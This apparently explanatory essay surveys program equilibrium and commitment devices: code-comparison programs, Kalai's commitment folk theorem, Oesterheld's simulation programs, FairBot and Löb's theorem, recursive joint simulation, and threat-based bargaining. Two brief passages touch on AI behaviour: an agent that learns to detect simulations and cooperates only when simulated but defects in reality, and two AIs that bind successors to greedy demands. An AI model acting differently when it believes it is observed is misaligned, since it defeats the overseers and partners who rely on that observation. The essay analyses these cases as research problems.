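A fair bargain in the Scheduling Game would be to toss one coin to decide whether to meet in slot 1 or slot 2. Each player would average 2. Tennenholtz's programs can't do this, because each program draws its action separately. If both choose evenly between slots 1 and 2, they match only half the time and average 1 each. No pair of independent mixtures gives both players more than 1, so the player who does worse would do at least as well in slot 3, the inefficient compromise.

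Kalai and colleagues give an example where each player either fights or relinquishes. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0, and if neither fights, both get 0. The minmax payoff is 2. A joint coin toss to decide who fights would give each player an average of 5. If instead each fights independently with probability p, each averages

2p² + 10p(1 − p) = 10p − 8p².

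This is highest, at 3⅛, when p = 5/8. The players then waste more than half their encounters by both fighting or both relinquishing.

### Drawing a lottery together

The *commitment folk theorem* of Kalai and colleagues closes this gap. For any finite two-player game, they construct a set of *commitment devices*, rules that respond to each other as programs do. In equilibrium, these devices can produce every feasible payoff pair that gives each player at least their minmax payoff, including pairs that require a joint lottery.

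Each player submits a description of a lottery over outcomes of the base game, a number between 0 and 1, and a fall-back action. If the two descriptions match, the devices add the two numbers, keep the fractional part of the sum, and use it to draw an outcome from the lottery. Otherwise, both players take their fall-back actions.

Suppose both players in the Scheduling Game describe an even lottery between slots 1 and 2, with results up to 0.5 meaning slot 1. Player 1 submits 0.7 and player 2 submits 0.6. The sum is 1.3, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.3, so they meet in slot 1. Neither player can bias the draw. If player 2's number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so is the result, whatever number player 1 submits.

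Each player draws the fall-back action from the mixture that holds the other to the minmax payoff. A player who describes a different lottery therefore faces the minmax mixture and averages at most 3/7 instead of 2. But both players draw their fall-back actions before the devices meet, so a device that could read the other player's action would match it and get at least 1. Kalai and colleagues deliberately leave out devices that react to the other player's fall-back action. Tennenholtz's programs avoid this problem because they reveal only probabilities, and the draw comes later. His programs are more flexible than the devices, but they reach fewer payoffs because he does not let players randomise when choosing which program to submit.

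The players can run the lottery without an outside referee. Kalai and colleagues suggest that each player could seal the number 1 or 2 in an envelope, with one outcome if the numbers match and the other if they don't. Instead of using an envelope, a player could publish a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Only that player would know which until they revealed the factors.

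Players may also decline to commit and play the base game directly, which is why Kalai and colleagues call the commitments voluntary. But a player who declines faces the other's fall-back action, just like a player who describes the wrong lottery, so declining gives nobody more than their minmax payoff.

### Punishment without a willing punisher

In a repeated game, a threat is credible only if the punisher will still want to carry it out when the time comes. A player in a program game accepts the loss from punishing when they submit their program. The code then carries out the punishment, even if the player would prefer to call it off after seeing the other player's program.

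Program equilibria therefore don't need rewards for punishers, or the conditions that make such rewards possible. In Fudenberg and Maskin's game, where three players gain only if they all choose the same option, programs can keep everyone's payoff at 0, below the lower limit of 1/4 in the repeated game. Under the agreed program, two players choose one option and the third chooses the other. The third player would gain by matching the other two, but if that player's program text changes, the other two programs choose different options from each other and the payoff is still 0.

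Exact comparison also stops players from softening their own threats. Suppose the agreed outcome in the Scheduling Game is slot 1, which gives player 2 a payoff of 1. Player 2 thinks there is a probability ε that player 1 will instead submit a program that always picks slot 1. The agreed program would punish this harmless rival and earn player 2 only 1/7, when matching it would earn 1. Player 2 could write a milder program that makes an exception. But the milder program has a different text, so player 1's program would punish it if player 1 had submitted the agreed text after all, and player 2 would get 3/7. Player 2 does at least as well with the agreed program if

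(1 − ε) + ε/7 ≥ (1 − ε)(3/7) + ε,

which holds as long as ε is at most 40%. Up to that point, player 2 will submit a program that may punish a harmless rival at player 2's own expense.

All this depends on the submitted code determining what happens. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that players may find it hard to prove that the code they have shared governs their behaviour. If player 2 can override the program after the comparison, it again matters whether player 2 would want to punish. And if player 1's program can't read player 2's, it can't respond to a change.

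### One extra space

Van der Hoek and colleagues report J. V. Howard's observation that adding spaces to his program would make it a different "type" of player, even though in most programming languages the spaces don't change what a program does. Suppose two players both want to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One writes "if the texts match, cooperate; otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Each program detects a difference and defects, so both players get 1, the same as if neither had tried to cooperate. If each player independently picks one of k equally likely wordings, they average 1 + 1/k, which is only 1.01 with a hundred wordings.

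In the Scheduling Game, the mistake can leave both players worse off than meeting in slot 3, the inefficient compromise. Suppose both players submit Tennenholtz's program for meeting in slot 1, but one copy has an extra space. Each program then holds the other player to the minmax payoff. They pick the same slot only about 31% of the time, and each player averages 3/7. Meeting in slot 1 would have given them 3 and 1, and meeting in slot 3 would have given them 1 each.

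An obvious remedy is to compare the programs' behavior instead of their code. This is difficult because, as van der Hoek and colleagues explain, no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike. Later work uses more limited checks that let programs tolerate code that is written differently.

Players could instead agree on a text beforehand, but that assumes much of the cooperation that the programs were meant to produce. DiGiovanni and Clifton report Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes's criticism that such commitments are not robust to new contracts, since they cooperate only with the exact programs in the equilibrium. DiGiovanni and Clifton also doubt that independently trained neural networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had deliberately coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that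 revealing source code may be impractical.

### Which equilibrium?

Players who agree on how to format their code must also agree on a target. Suppose player 1 submits the program for slot 1 and player 2 submits the one for slot 2. Either program would be an equilibrium if both players submitted it, but together the two programs punish each other and leave both players with 3/7. The programs punish a rival who wants a different bargain or has added a space just as they punish one who intends to cheat.

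Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't determine which target the players should choose, because every target it covers is an equilibrium for the same reason. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the example of a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of possible contracts. A sale takes place only if both sign the same one. Kalai and colleagues find it hard to imagine this happening without communication, but think it fairly likely if the two can talk first, even when nothing they say is binding. Talking will help most when the players only need to know which contract to sign, but in the Scheduling Game they also disagree about which one is better.

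DiGiovanni and colleagues observe that researchers studying program games have focused on equilibria and written little about players who fail to coordinate on one. Players who meet only once cannot correct that failure, and if their programs compare code, any mismatch also triggers the full punishment.

### When players have private information

So far the players have known each other's payoffs. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) extends the commitment folk theorem to players with private information about themselves. Each player learns this information, called their *type*, before making a commitment. An equilibrium must give every type at least what that type could secure against punishment. It must also be *incentive compatible*, which means that no type can gain by pretending to be another.

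Incentive compatibility can rule out efficient outcomes. DiGiovanni and Clifton use an example, adapted from Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar, in which two countries dispute a territory and country 1 doesn't know whether country 2 is strong. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1. Country 2 wins 80% of the time if strong and 20% if weak, and country 1 thinks there is a 10% chance that it is strong. A strong country 2 expects 0.7 from war, so it won't accept a smaller share. Country 1 expects 0.64 from war, so it won't give away 0.7 whether or not country 2 is strong. Both sides would prefer peace if country 2 got 0.8 when strong and 0.2 when weak, but then a weak country 2 would claim to be strong to get the larger share.

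In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. A strong country 2 may therefore prefer to fight. DiGiovanni and Clifton let commitments control disclosure as well as actions. Country 2's device reveals its information only to a device that commits country 1 to the agreed split and to leaving the weak point alone. With verified disclosure, nobody can gain by lying, and DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibria include every efficient outcome that gives each type at least what it could secure even when punished.

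Their proof follows the same pattern as Tennenholtz's. If all the devices match, they reveal their owners' types to each other and carry out the agreed plan. If one player submits a different device, the other devices share information among themselves and impose the harshest punishment they can. They reveal nothing to that player, who might find a better reply to the punishment if they knew the others' types.

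Private information also changes the comparison with repeated games. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* shows that, for a class of games that includes contributions to a public good, one-shot commitments can achieve every equilibrium payoff of the infinitely repeated game, as well as some that repetition can't.

Another problem with readable code is that a rival who reads the whole program may find a player's private information in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read all of each other's code and report only what the commitments allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

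## Programs that respond to what the other does, not how it is written

The code-comparison program punishes a player whose program differs from it by even an extra space. On a rival view, a program should respond to a difference only if it affects behaviour. The obvious way to do this in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to run the other program and copy its action. But if both players submit such a program, neither program ever acts, because player 1's program runs player 2's, which runs player 1's, and so on forever.

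Two programs that each run the other to decide what to do can loop forever. Researchers have avoided this by giving a program a small chance of acting without running the other, or by having it prove what the other will do instead of running it.

### Simulation with a chance of stopping

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that does the following:

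1. With a small probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one, and take whatever action it takes.

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 1%. Player 1's program will probably simulate player 2's, which will probably simulate player 1's, and so on, but at each level there is a 1% chance that the program cooperates outright and the chain ends. The chance of at least n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. On average they need (1 − ε)/ε simulations, which is 99 here.

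The program at the bottom of the chain cooperates, the program above it responds by cooperating too, and so on up to the real programs. Both players therefore cooperate every time, even though each program has only a 1% chance of cooperating outright.

Neither player needs to know how the other's program is written. A copy with an extra space gets the same response as an exact copy, and so does a program that always cooperates. Even the simple copying program now works, because one program with a chance of stopping is enough to end the chain.

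### What a defector earns

If player 1 switches to a program that always defects, player 2's program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise sees the defection and copies it. Player 1 then averages

3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

Cooperating earns 2, so always defecting doesn't pay if ε is at most 1/2.

Player 1 could also try defecting only some of the time. Suppose player 1's program cooperates with probability x. The simulated run and the real run use separate random draws, so player 2's program cooperates with probability y = ε + (1 − ε)x. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, so player 1 averages

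1 − x + 2y = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)x.

If ε is below 1/2, this is highest at x = 1, where it equals 2. Player 1 can't do better with a program that cooperates only when simulated, because it gets the same input in the simulation as in the real game. So when ε is at most 1/2, cooperating is a best reply among all programs that halt.

### Proving that the other program will cooperate

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and programs are encoded as numbers so that the axioms can describe them.

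Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must work out what the other will prove, which seems to create the same loop as before. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. About 95% wrongly guessed that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

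The reason is a result in logic called *Löb's theorem*. Suppose a formal system can prove the conditional statement "if P is provable, then P is true". Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove P itself. This would be trivial if formal systems could always prove such conditionals, but they can't in general prove that their own proofs are reliable. Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with applying the theorem to FairBot. The argument goes as follows:

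1. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If P is provable, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, and so it cooperates. Hence, if P is provable, P is true.
3. Step 2 relies only on how the programs are defined, so Peano Arithmetic can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove P.
5. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

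Step 2 shows what would happen if a proof of P existed, without assuming that there is one. Löb's theorem then establishes that P is provable. As Critch and colleagues explain, the theorem's proof avoids an endless regress by constructing a sentence that refers to itself, roughly "if this sentence can be verified, both programs cooperate".

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Critch and colleagues therefore consider programs that try every proof up to k characters long, and show that two copies still cooperate if k is large enough. If k is only 10, even the proof that an unconditional cooperator will cooperate is too long to find.

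They also consider the mirror image of this program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies with a large enough k defect against each other, even though the program sounds more trusting. The same argument applies with the two actions swapped, so each copy finds a proof that the other will defect. To get cooperation, the players must write programs that require a proof before cooperating.

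Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they use different axioms. A FairBot will also cooperate with Oesterheld's program. If there is a proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates, FairBot finds it and cooperates, and Oesterheld's program then cooperates too, either by copying FairBot or outright. Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists.

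In practice, finding a proof is much harder than running a simulation. The time needed to try every possible string grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that programs could search more cleverly, and that two programs would finish in a fraction of a second if they tried the right proof first. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, warn that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas simulating one only requires running it. Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in *49*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, that he thinks of the proofs partly as a metaphor for the well-founded beliefs that players might have about each other.

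### What these programs still punish

Both approaches still rely on punishment. If a player switches from cooperating to always defecting, their payoff falls from 2 to 1 + 2ε against Oesterheld's program, and from 2 to 1 against FairBot, which never cooperates with a defector as long as its axioms are sound. If the rival's program cooperated regardless, the defector would get 3. Players still have to fear punishment for defecting, but no longer for writing an equivalent program in an unfamiliar way, as they did with the code-comparison program.

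Some programs punish more harshly than others. Suppose a player's program cooperates 95% of the time. Oesterheld's program, with ε = 1%, also cooperates about 95% of the time in response, and the player averages 1.95. FairBot can't prove that the player will cooperate, so it always defects and the player averages 0.05. Critch and colleagues describe a gentler version of FairBot that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other program cooperates with probability at least q.

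Oesterheld told Filan that game theory has no clear answer to how much to punish someone for defecting 5% more often. He also said that researchers have not turned "robustness" into a formal solution concept. They judge case by case which changes to a program are harmless. One game theorist found this strange when Oesterheld and his co-authors presented their work at a conference.

FairBot still punishes some players for how they write their programs. If a program always cooperates but its code is too tangled for FairBot to prove this, FairBot defects. Critch and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because it rewards players for making their programs easy to check. But a player whose program is a large neural network may have no way to do that, and is then punished much like the player whose program had an extra space.

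Even a program that responds only to behaviour can punish a harmless change if it checks how the other program would behave towards someone else. Barasz and colleagues think FairBot wastes an opportunity by cooperating with programs that always cooperate, since it could safely exploit them. They introduce PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against an unconditional defector. Two PrudentBots cooperate, but if one player replaces PrudentBot with a program that always cooperates, that player's payoff drops from 2 to 0. The new program treats its opponent exactly as the old one did, but PrudentBot punishes the player because the new program would also cooperate with an unconditional defector.

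### From repeated-game strategies to programs

Oesterheld compares his program to *tit for tat*, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous action. The program's outright cooperation corresponds to the first round, and its simulation takes the place of the previous round.

The same method turns other repeated-game strategies for two players into programs for a single play. With probability ε, the program takes the strategy's opening action. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and responds to the resulting action as the strategy would if the other player had taken that action in the previous round. Oesterheld proves that the resulting programs inherit properties of the original strategies.

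The probability of continuing, 1 − ε, corresponds to the discount factor δ. Always defecting averages 3 − 2δ against tit for tat, as it does against grim trigger. Substituting δ = 1 − ε gives 1 + 2ε, which is what a defector earns against the program. The threshold of ε = 1/2 is therefore the same as the threshold of δ = 1/2 in the repeated game. For a player submitting a program, though, the decision depends on how likely the other program is to check its opponent's behavior before acting, rather than on patience.

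Oesterheld's programs respond only to the other player's latest action, so they can't follow grim trigger, which depends on whether anyone has ever defected. They also can't safely simulate two opponents at once, because if each simulation usually starts two more, the number of simulations tends to double at each level. Cooper and colleagues calculate that for ε below 1/2, the chance that this process ever ends is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 1% when ε is 1%.

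Simulating just one opponent is sometimes enough. In their three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperator gives every player 1, including themselves, and each defector keeps 2 instead. The programs cooperate with probability ε and otherwise copy a randomly chosen opponent. If player 1 starts defecting with probability q, the others defect with some probability p. Each of them has an equal chance of copying player 1 or the third player, so

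p = (1 − ε)(q + p)/2, and hence p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

Player 1 gains q from defecting and loses 2p because the other two cooperate less. Defecting therefore doesn't benefit Player 1 if ε is at most 1/3.

This works because a defection hurts everyone, so nobody needs to know who defected first. Cooper and colleagues give another game in which it does matter who defected first. Players 2 and 3 each choose between giving everyone 3 and keeping 8 for themselves, while player 1 can fine either of them 3 and give the money to the other. If player 1's program simulates player 2 and the simulation shows a defection, player 2 might be the original offender or might be punishing player 3, so player 1 doesn't know whom to fine.

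### Watching a simulated meeting together

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) avoids these problems by replacing the separate simulations with a shared one. Before the agents act, a device simulates their whole meeting and shows both of them what happened in the simulation.

A single simulation wouldn't help agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that had just watched a simulation would know that it was in the real meeting and that nobody would respond to its next move, so it would defect, like a player in the last round of a repeated game with a known end.

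Kovarik and colleagues therefore give the simulated agents the device as well. Each time, the device runs a further simulation with probability p and otherwise runs none, so the process eventually stops. Agents see the results of all the simulations nested inside their own meeting, but they can't tell whether they are simulated themselves. Only the real agents' actions affect the payoffs.

Suppose both agents follow grim trigger, cooperating unless they have seen a defection in any of the simulations. An agent who has seen only cooperation has a probability of 1 − p of being real. If the agent is real, defecting raises the payoff from 2 to 3. If the agent is simulated, everyone further up will see the defection and defect, which lowers the real payoff from 2 to 1. Cooperating is therefore at least as good if

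p ≥ 1 − p, or p ≥ 1/2.

This is again the threshold for grim trigger in the repeated game. Kovarik and colleagues prove that, for every base game and every combination of strategies, the simulation game gives the same expected payoffs as a repeated game with discount factor p.

The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round of the repeated game, and the real meeting to the last. If rounds are numbered from 0, round k has weight (1 − p)pᵏ in a player's average payoff in the repeated game. In the simulation game only the real meeting counts, and the probability that it comes after exactly k simulated ones is also (1 − p)pᵏ. A player's average payoff is therefore the same in both games.

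Philosophers disagree about what probability an agent should assign to being in a simulation, but the dispute matters little here because agents choose their actions only after seeing how many simulations took place below them. Kovarik and colleagues show that two of the three leading methods then assign the same probabilities, which match a repeated-game player's beliefs about how many rounds remain. A more serious problem is that an agent who learned to detect simulations could cooperate in all of them and defect in reality.

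Because the games are equivalent, the folk theorem carries over, including its unfair outcomes. In an example from Kovarik and colleagues, agents use grim trigger to make one side accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10. With p = 99%, this happens in about 10% of real meetings, and the players average about 2.10 and 1.79 instead of 2 each. Kovarik and colleagues expect players to use the device only if everyone does better than in the game without it, since each player has to agree to delegate to an agent that the device can simulate. That would exclude outcomes worse than mutual defection, but not the one in which a player averages 1.79.

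### Shared and private random numbers

Cooper and colleagues show how programs can achieve much the same result without a device. Each program receives a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and the position of the first number below ε determines how many levels of simulation it runs. It then simulates all the programs with one or more numbers removed from the front of the sequence, so that they run fewer levels. The simulations can't go deeper than the number of levels set at the start, however many opponents there are. The program can also respond to the whole history of play. The number of simulations grows very quickly with depth, but most are duplicates, so storing the results keeps the expected running time finite.

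The payoffs that such programs can support depend mainly on whether the players share the same random numbers.

| Programs | Random numbers | Games | Payoffs supported in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld's | Private | Two players | Only part of the folk theorem's range |
| Cooper and colleagues' | Shared | Any number of players | Every feasible profile that gives each player more than the minmax payoff, including those that need a joint lottery |
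| Cooper and colleagues' | Private | Any number of players, with additively separable payoffs | Every profile above the minmax payoffs that players can reach by randomising independently |
| Cooper and colleagues' | Private | Other games | Only part of the range, even with two players |

Payoffs are *additively separable* if each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. The Prisoner's Dilemma used so far has this property, and so does the game with fines. In the game with fines, player 1's program can now look back through the history and fine whoever defected first. A defector gains 5, but loses 3 to the fine and another 3 because the other player defects in response. Each punisher detects the defection with probability at least 1 − ε, so defecting brings no net gain if 5 ≤ 6(1 − ε), that is, if ε ≤ 1/6.

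Private randomness causes trouble in other games because a program that tosses a coin may get a different result in the simulation than in reality. Suppose a lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 5 instead of 3. Always defecting against Oesterheld's program earns only 1 + 4ε, which is still less than 2 if ε is small. But a program that defects a quarter of the time averages at least 2.125, however small ε is. Some of its real defections earn 5 because it cooperated in the simulation and so goes unpunished. It is also sometimes punished when it really cooperates, but this doesn't lower its average enough to cancel the gain.

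Cooper and colleagues derive a general test for when small deviations of this kind defeat their own programs too. The test takes what a player gains by deviating while the others comply and subtracts what the player loses by complying while the others punish. If the result is positive under every available punishment, their programs can't support the outcome with private random numbers. When a lone defector gets 5, the gain is 3 and the loss is 2, so mutual cooperation fails the test. When a lone defector gets 3, the gain is only 1, which is less than the loss, so the test doesn't rule out cooperation. The code-comparison program and FairBot support cooperation in both cases, because neither cooperates with a program that sometimes defects.

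Running more simulations can help. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Money sent is doubled, and player 2 then either keeps all $6 or returns $4. Suppose player 2's program is greedy with probability q. If player 1's program runs a single simulation and sends the money only if player 2's program is fair in it, player 2 averages

(1 − q)(2 + 4q),

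which reaches 2.25 at q = 1/4. Player 2 therefore does better by being greedy some of the time. If player 1's program runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, player 2 averages

(1 − q)²(2 + 4q),

which is never more than 2. Player 2 then does best by always being fair. Player 1's program can safely run two simulations here because player 2's program doesn't simulate anything in return.

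But no amount of simulation closes the gap completely. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who divide 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, they get 10 each. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. With shared random numbers, the other two can notice a defection at the same time and hire lawyers together. The simulations also reveal whether a program has used private randomness, so the pirates can punish that too.

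With private random numbers, the first pirate can profit by defecting three-quarters of the time. Each of the others then independently notices with probability at most 3/4. The first pirate averages 10.75 if they respond by hiring lawyers, because often only one of them does, and still averages about 10.66 if they respond by defecting.

Cooper and colleagues prove that the pirates can't fix this with any programs that rely only on simulation and private random numbers, as long as the programs' halting doesn't depend on what the others choose. A program can only detect deviations at lower levels of simulation than its own, so a pirate can avoid detection by deviating only when it runs many levels. To deter this, another pirate must run at least one level more with a probability of 3/4 or higher. But the first pirate must then do the same to deter the second, and so on without end. Which payoffs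 such programs can support in general remains open.

### Copying a rival who insists

Copying works in the Prisoner's Dilemma because a defector suffers when the other player also defects. In the Scheduling Game, copying instead rewards the other player for insisting on one slot. Suppose player 1's program picks slot 1 with probability ε and otherwise simulates player 2's program and picks the same slot. Player 2 can submit a program that always picks slot 2 and get 3(1 − ε). When ε is 1%, player 2 gets 2.97 and player 1 gets only 0.99.

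Player 1 could respond with a program that refuses to meet in slot 2. But if player 2's program always picks slot 2, the refusal leaves both players with nothing. Reading the other program's behaviour correctly prevents accidental punishment, but player 1 still has to decide how to respond to a rival who really wants a different bargain.

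## Refusing greedy demands in one-shot bargaining

The *Nash demand game* is a simple model of rivals who want different bargains. Two players have a fixed sum of 10 units to divide, and each names a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 10 units or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing.

Suppose player 1 demands 7 and player 2 demands 3. Player 1 would get nothing by asking for more and would get less by asking for less, and the same is true of player 2. This reasoning applies to any two demands that add up to 10, so every efficient split is a Nash equilibrium, including (5, 5), (9, 1) and (10, 0). Both players demanding 10 is also an equilibrium, though a wasteful one, since neither can gain by asking for less.

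Players need to deter defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma and greedy demands in the demand game. Whether a demand is greedy depends on the split they had in mind. A player who is certain that the other will demand 5 can't do better than demand 5. But if the player thinks the other will demand only 4 with probability p, demanding 6 earns 6p on average, which is more than 5 if p is above 5/6.

### Threats that set the price of disagreement

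Players who fail to agree may be able to hurt each other more than they would by walking away. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory of bargaining to cover threats of such harm. Each player first chooses a threat and then a demand. If the demands are incompatible, both players must carry out their threats, so the threats determine their payoffs when they disagree.

To pick one equilibrium from the many, Nash supposed that the players are slightly unsure which demands are compatible. As this uncertainty shrinks, they approach the split that maximises the product of their gains over disagreement. If disagreement gives them d₁ and d₂ and they have 10 units to divide, player 1 gets

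(10 + d₁ − d₂)/2.

If disagreement gives both players 0, each gets 5. If player 1 can instead threaten an outcome of −1 for player 1 and −5 for player 2, player 1's share rises to 7. Carrying out the threat would hurt player 1 too, but player 1 doesn't expect to have to, because player 2 would rather accept 3.

Nash assumes that players can't go back on their threats. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, lets them choose whether to commit. With two players, Mao finds an equilibrium in which both still commit and then agree on Nash's solution. With three players, there may be no such equilibrium, at least if they must announce whether they will commit before choosing their threats.

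### The advantage of binding oneself first

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956; reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict*, 1960) explains how a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to compromise. For example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more. At a price of $17,000, the buyer would gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so they no longer have to bluff about refusing. A seller who knows about the bet can only accept $16,000 or keep the house.

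The bet is an imperfect commitment, because the seller could pay the third party to release the buyer. Schelling therefore also imagines a culture in which everyone treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. There, whoever makes the first firm offer wins, because the other can only accept or reject it and does better by accepting.

The result changes if the two bargain by letter and each is bound from the moment of signing. Both may sign before either letter arrives, in which case there is no sale. Schelling points out that a player known to be unreachable may have an advantage, because no letter from the other side can deter that player from committing.

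A program game resembles this exchange of letters. Before submitting a program, neither player can check whether the other has made a firm demand, and a program written to demand 6 units will do so whatever it reads.

### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a split of 10 units, and a responder either accepts it or refuses, leaving both with nothing. A responder who decides after hearing the offer does better by accepting 1 unit than by refusing, so a proposer who expects this keeps 9. If the responder has already visibly committed to refusing anything below 9, the proposer does best by keeping only 1.

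A responder who thinks that 5 is fair could commit to refusing anything less. But a proposer might believe that 4.99 is fair, and both would then get nothing over a difference of 0.01. *Ultimatum game*, an online article on decision theory, describes a compromise proposed by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The responder always accepts a fair offer, and accepts an unfair one with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it.

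If the proposer demands D units, where D is more than 5, the responder accepts with probability slightly below 5/D. The proposer then averages slightly less than D × 5/D = 5. For example, if the proposer demands 6, the responder might accept 83% of the time, which is just under 5/6. The proposer then averages 4.98 and the responder 3.32.

| Proposer demands | Responder accepts with probability just under | Proposer averages just under | Responder averages just under | Responder would get by always accepting |
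|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5/6 | 5 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 5 | 2.14 | 3 |
| 8 | 5/8 | 5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 9 | 5/9 | 5 | 0.56 | 1 |

The responder can accept greedier demands with slightly lower probability, so that the proposer's average payoff falls a little with each increase in the demand.

Outright refusal also deters a demand for 6, but if the proposer makes the demand anyway, both players get nothing. If the responder instead refuses with probability one in six, they lose about 1.67 units between them on average, 1 for the proposer and about 0.67 for the responder. The responder still has to commit in advance, which a program makes possible, because anyone deciding on the spot would rather take a certain 4 than run a one-in-six risk of getting nothing.

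The same method gives player 1 a better reply when player 2 insists on slot 2 in the Scheduling Game. A fair coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give each player an average of 2, so player 1's program can match player 2's slot with probability just under 2/3 and otherwise miss the meeting. Player 2 then averages just under 2, instead of the 2.97 they got when player 1's program copied their choice. Player 1 averages about 0.67, which is less than copying would give, but player 2 no longer has a reason to insist.

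When disagreement is very bad for both players, the responder needs to refuse only rarely. If disagreement left each player with −50 instead of 0, the responder could accept a demand for 6 about 98% of the time and the proposer would still average less than 5. The responder would average about 3, compared with −50 from always refusing.

The drawback is that a proposer has little to lose by trying. Suppose one responder in ten accepts every offer, the others accept a demand for 6 with probability 83%, and the proposer must choose a demand without knowing which kind of responder they face. Demanding 6 now averages

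6 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.83) ≈ 5.08,

so greed pays. The other responders would have to accept less than about 81% of the time to deter it. If they refused outright, they would deter the demand even if most responders accepted everything, as long as the share who did was below 5/6. As *Ultimatum game* notes, the presence of such pushovers can justify refusing more often than the basic formula suggests.

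### When players disagree about what is fair

Suppose both players in the demand game think they deserve 6 of the 10 units, perhaps because each believes they did more of the work. If both refuse to take less, they get nothing. But each could insist on 6 with probability 1/3 and settle for 4 with probability 2/3. A player who insists gets 6 two-thirds of the time, and a player who settles always gets 4, so both average 4, which is the share the other considers fair for them. Neither gains by exaggerating how much they deserve.

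They waste 2 units on average, and a wider disagreement wastes more. If each thought they deserved 9 units, each could settle with probability at most 1/9 without rewarding the other's claim, and they would average 1 unit each.

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) had earlier proposed a version without random refusals. Each player starts from the bargain they think fair and lists others that are less and less fair to themselves but also worse for the other player, and the two then look for a bargain both can accept. In Yudkowsky's example, player 1 thinks (12, 12) is fair, player 2 thinks (11, 13) is fair, and they get (8, 8) if they don't agree. They might settle on (10, 11). Player 1 can accept this because player 2 gets less than the 12 that player 1 thinks fair, and so hasn't profited from claiming 13. Player 2 can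 accept it for the same reason, since player 1 gets less than the 11 that player 2 thinks fair.

In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each player exactly what the other thinks is fair for them. Here that gives (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). The players have no incentive to exaggerate, since their opinions about fairness don't affect their own payoffs, but another commenter pointed out that this also leaves them no incentive to be honest. A spiteful player could claim that the other deserves very little and reduce the other's payoff without reducing their own. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a player who makes the bargain worse for the other also loses something.

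The size of the penalty is therefore a compromise. A heavier one gives players more incentive to be reasonable, but it wastes more when they honestly disagree. Some waste may be unavoidable. *Ultimatum game* reports an earlier proof by Armstrong that no bargaining solution can always be efficient and also give players no incentive to lie about their preferences.

### When two firm demands meet

In equilibrium, nobody makes a greedy demand and nobody has to refuse one, so a player seems to lose nothing by threatening to refuse. The main objection is that players who commit before learning of each other's commitments may not be in equilibrium. They may then have to carry out threats they meant only as deterrents.

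In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before discovering that the other has done the same. If they are dividing 10 units in the demand game, both then get nothing when they could have had 5 each.

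This can happen even if both AIs are rational. Suppose each is certain that the other will demand either 4 or 5. Demanding 6 is then the better choice for an AI that puts the chance of 4 above 5/6. Both AIs are wrong about each other, but a subjective equilibrium allows that.

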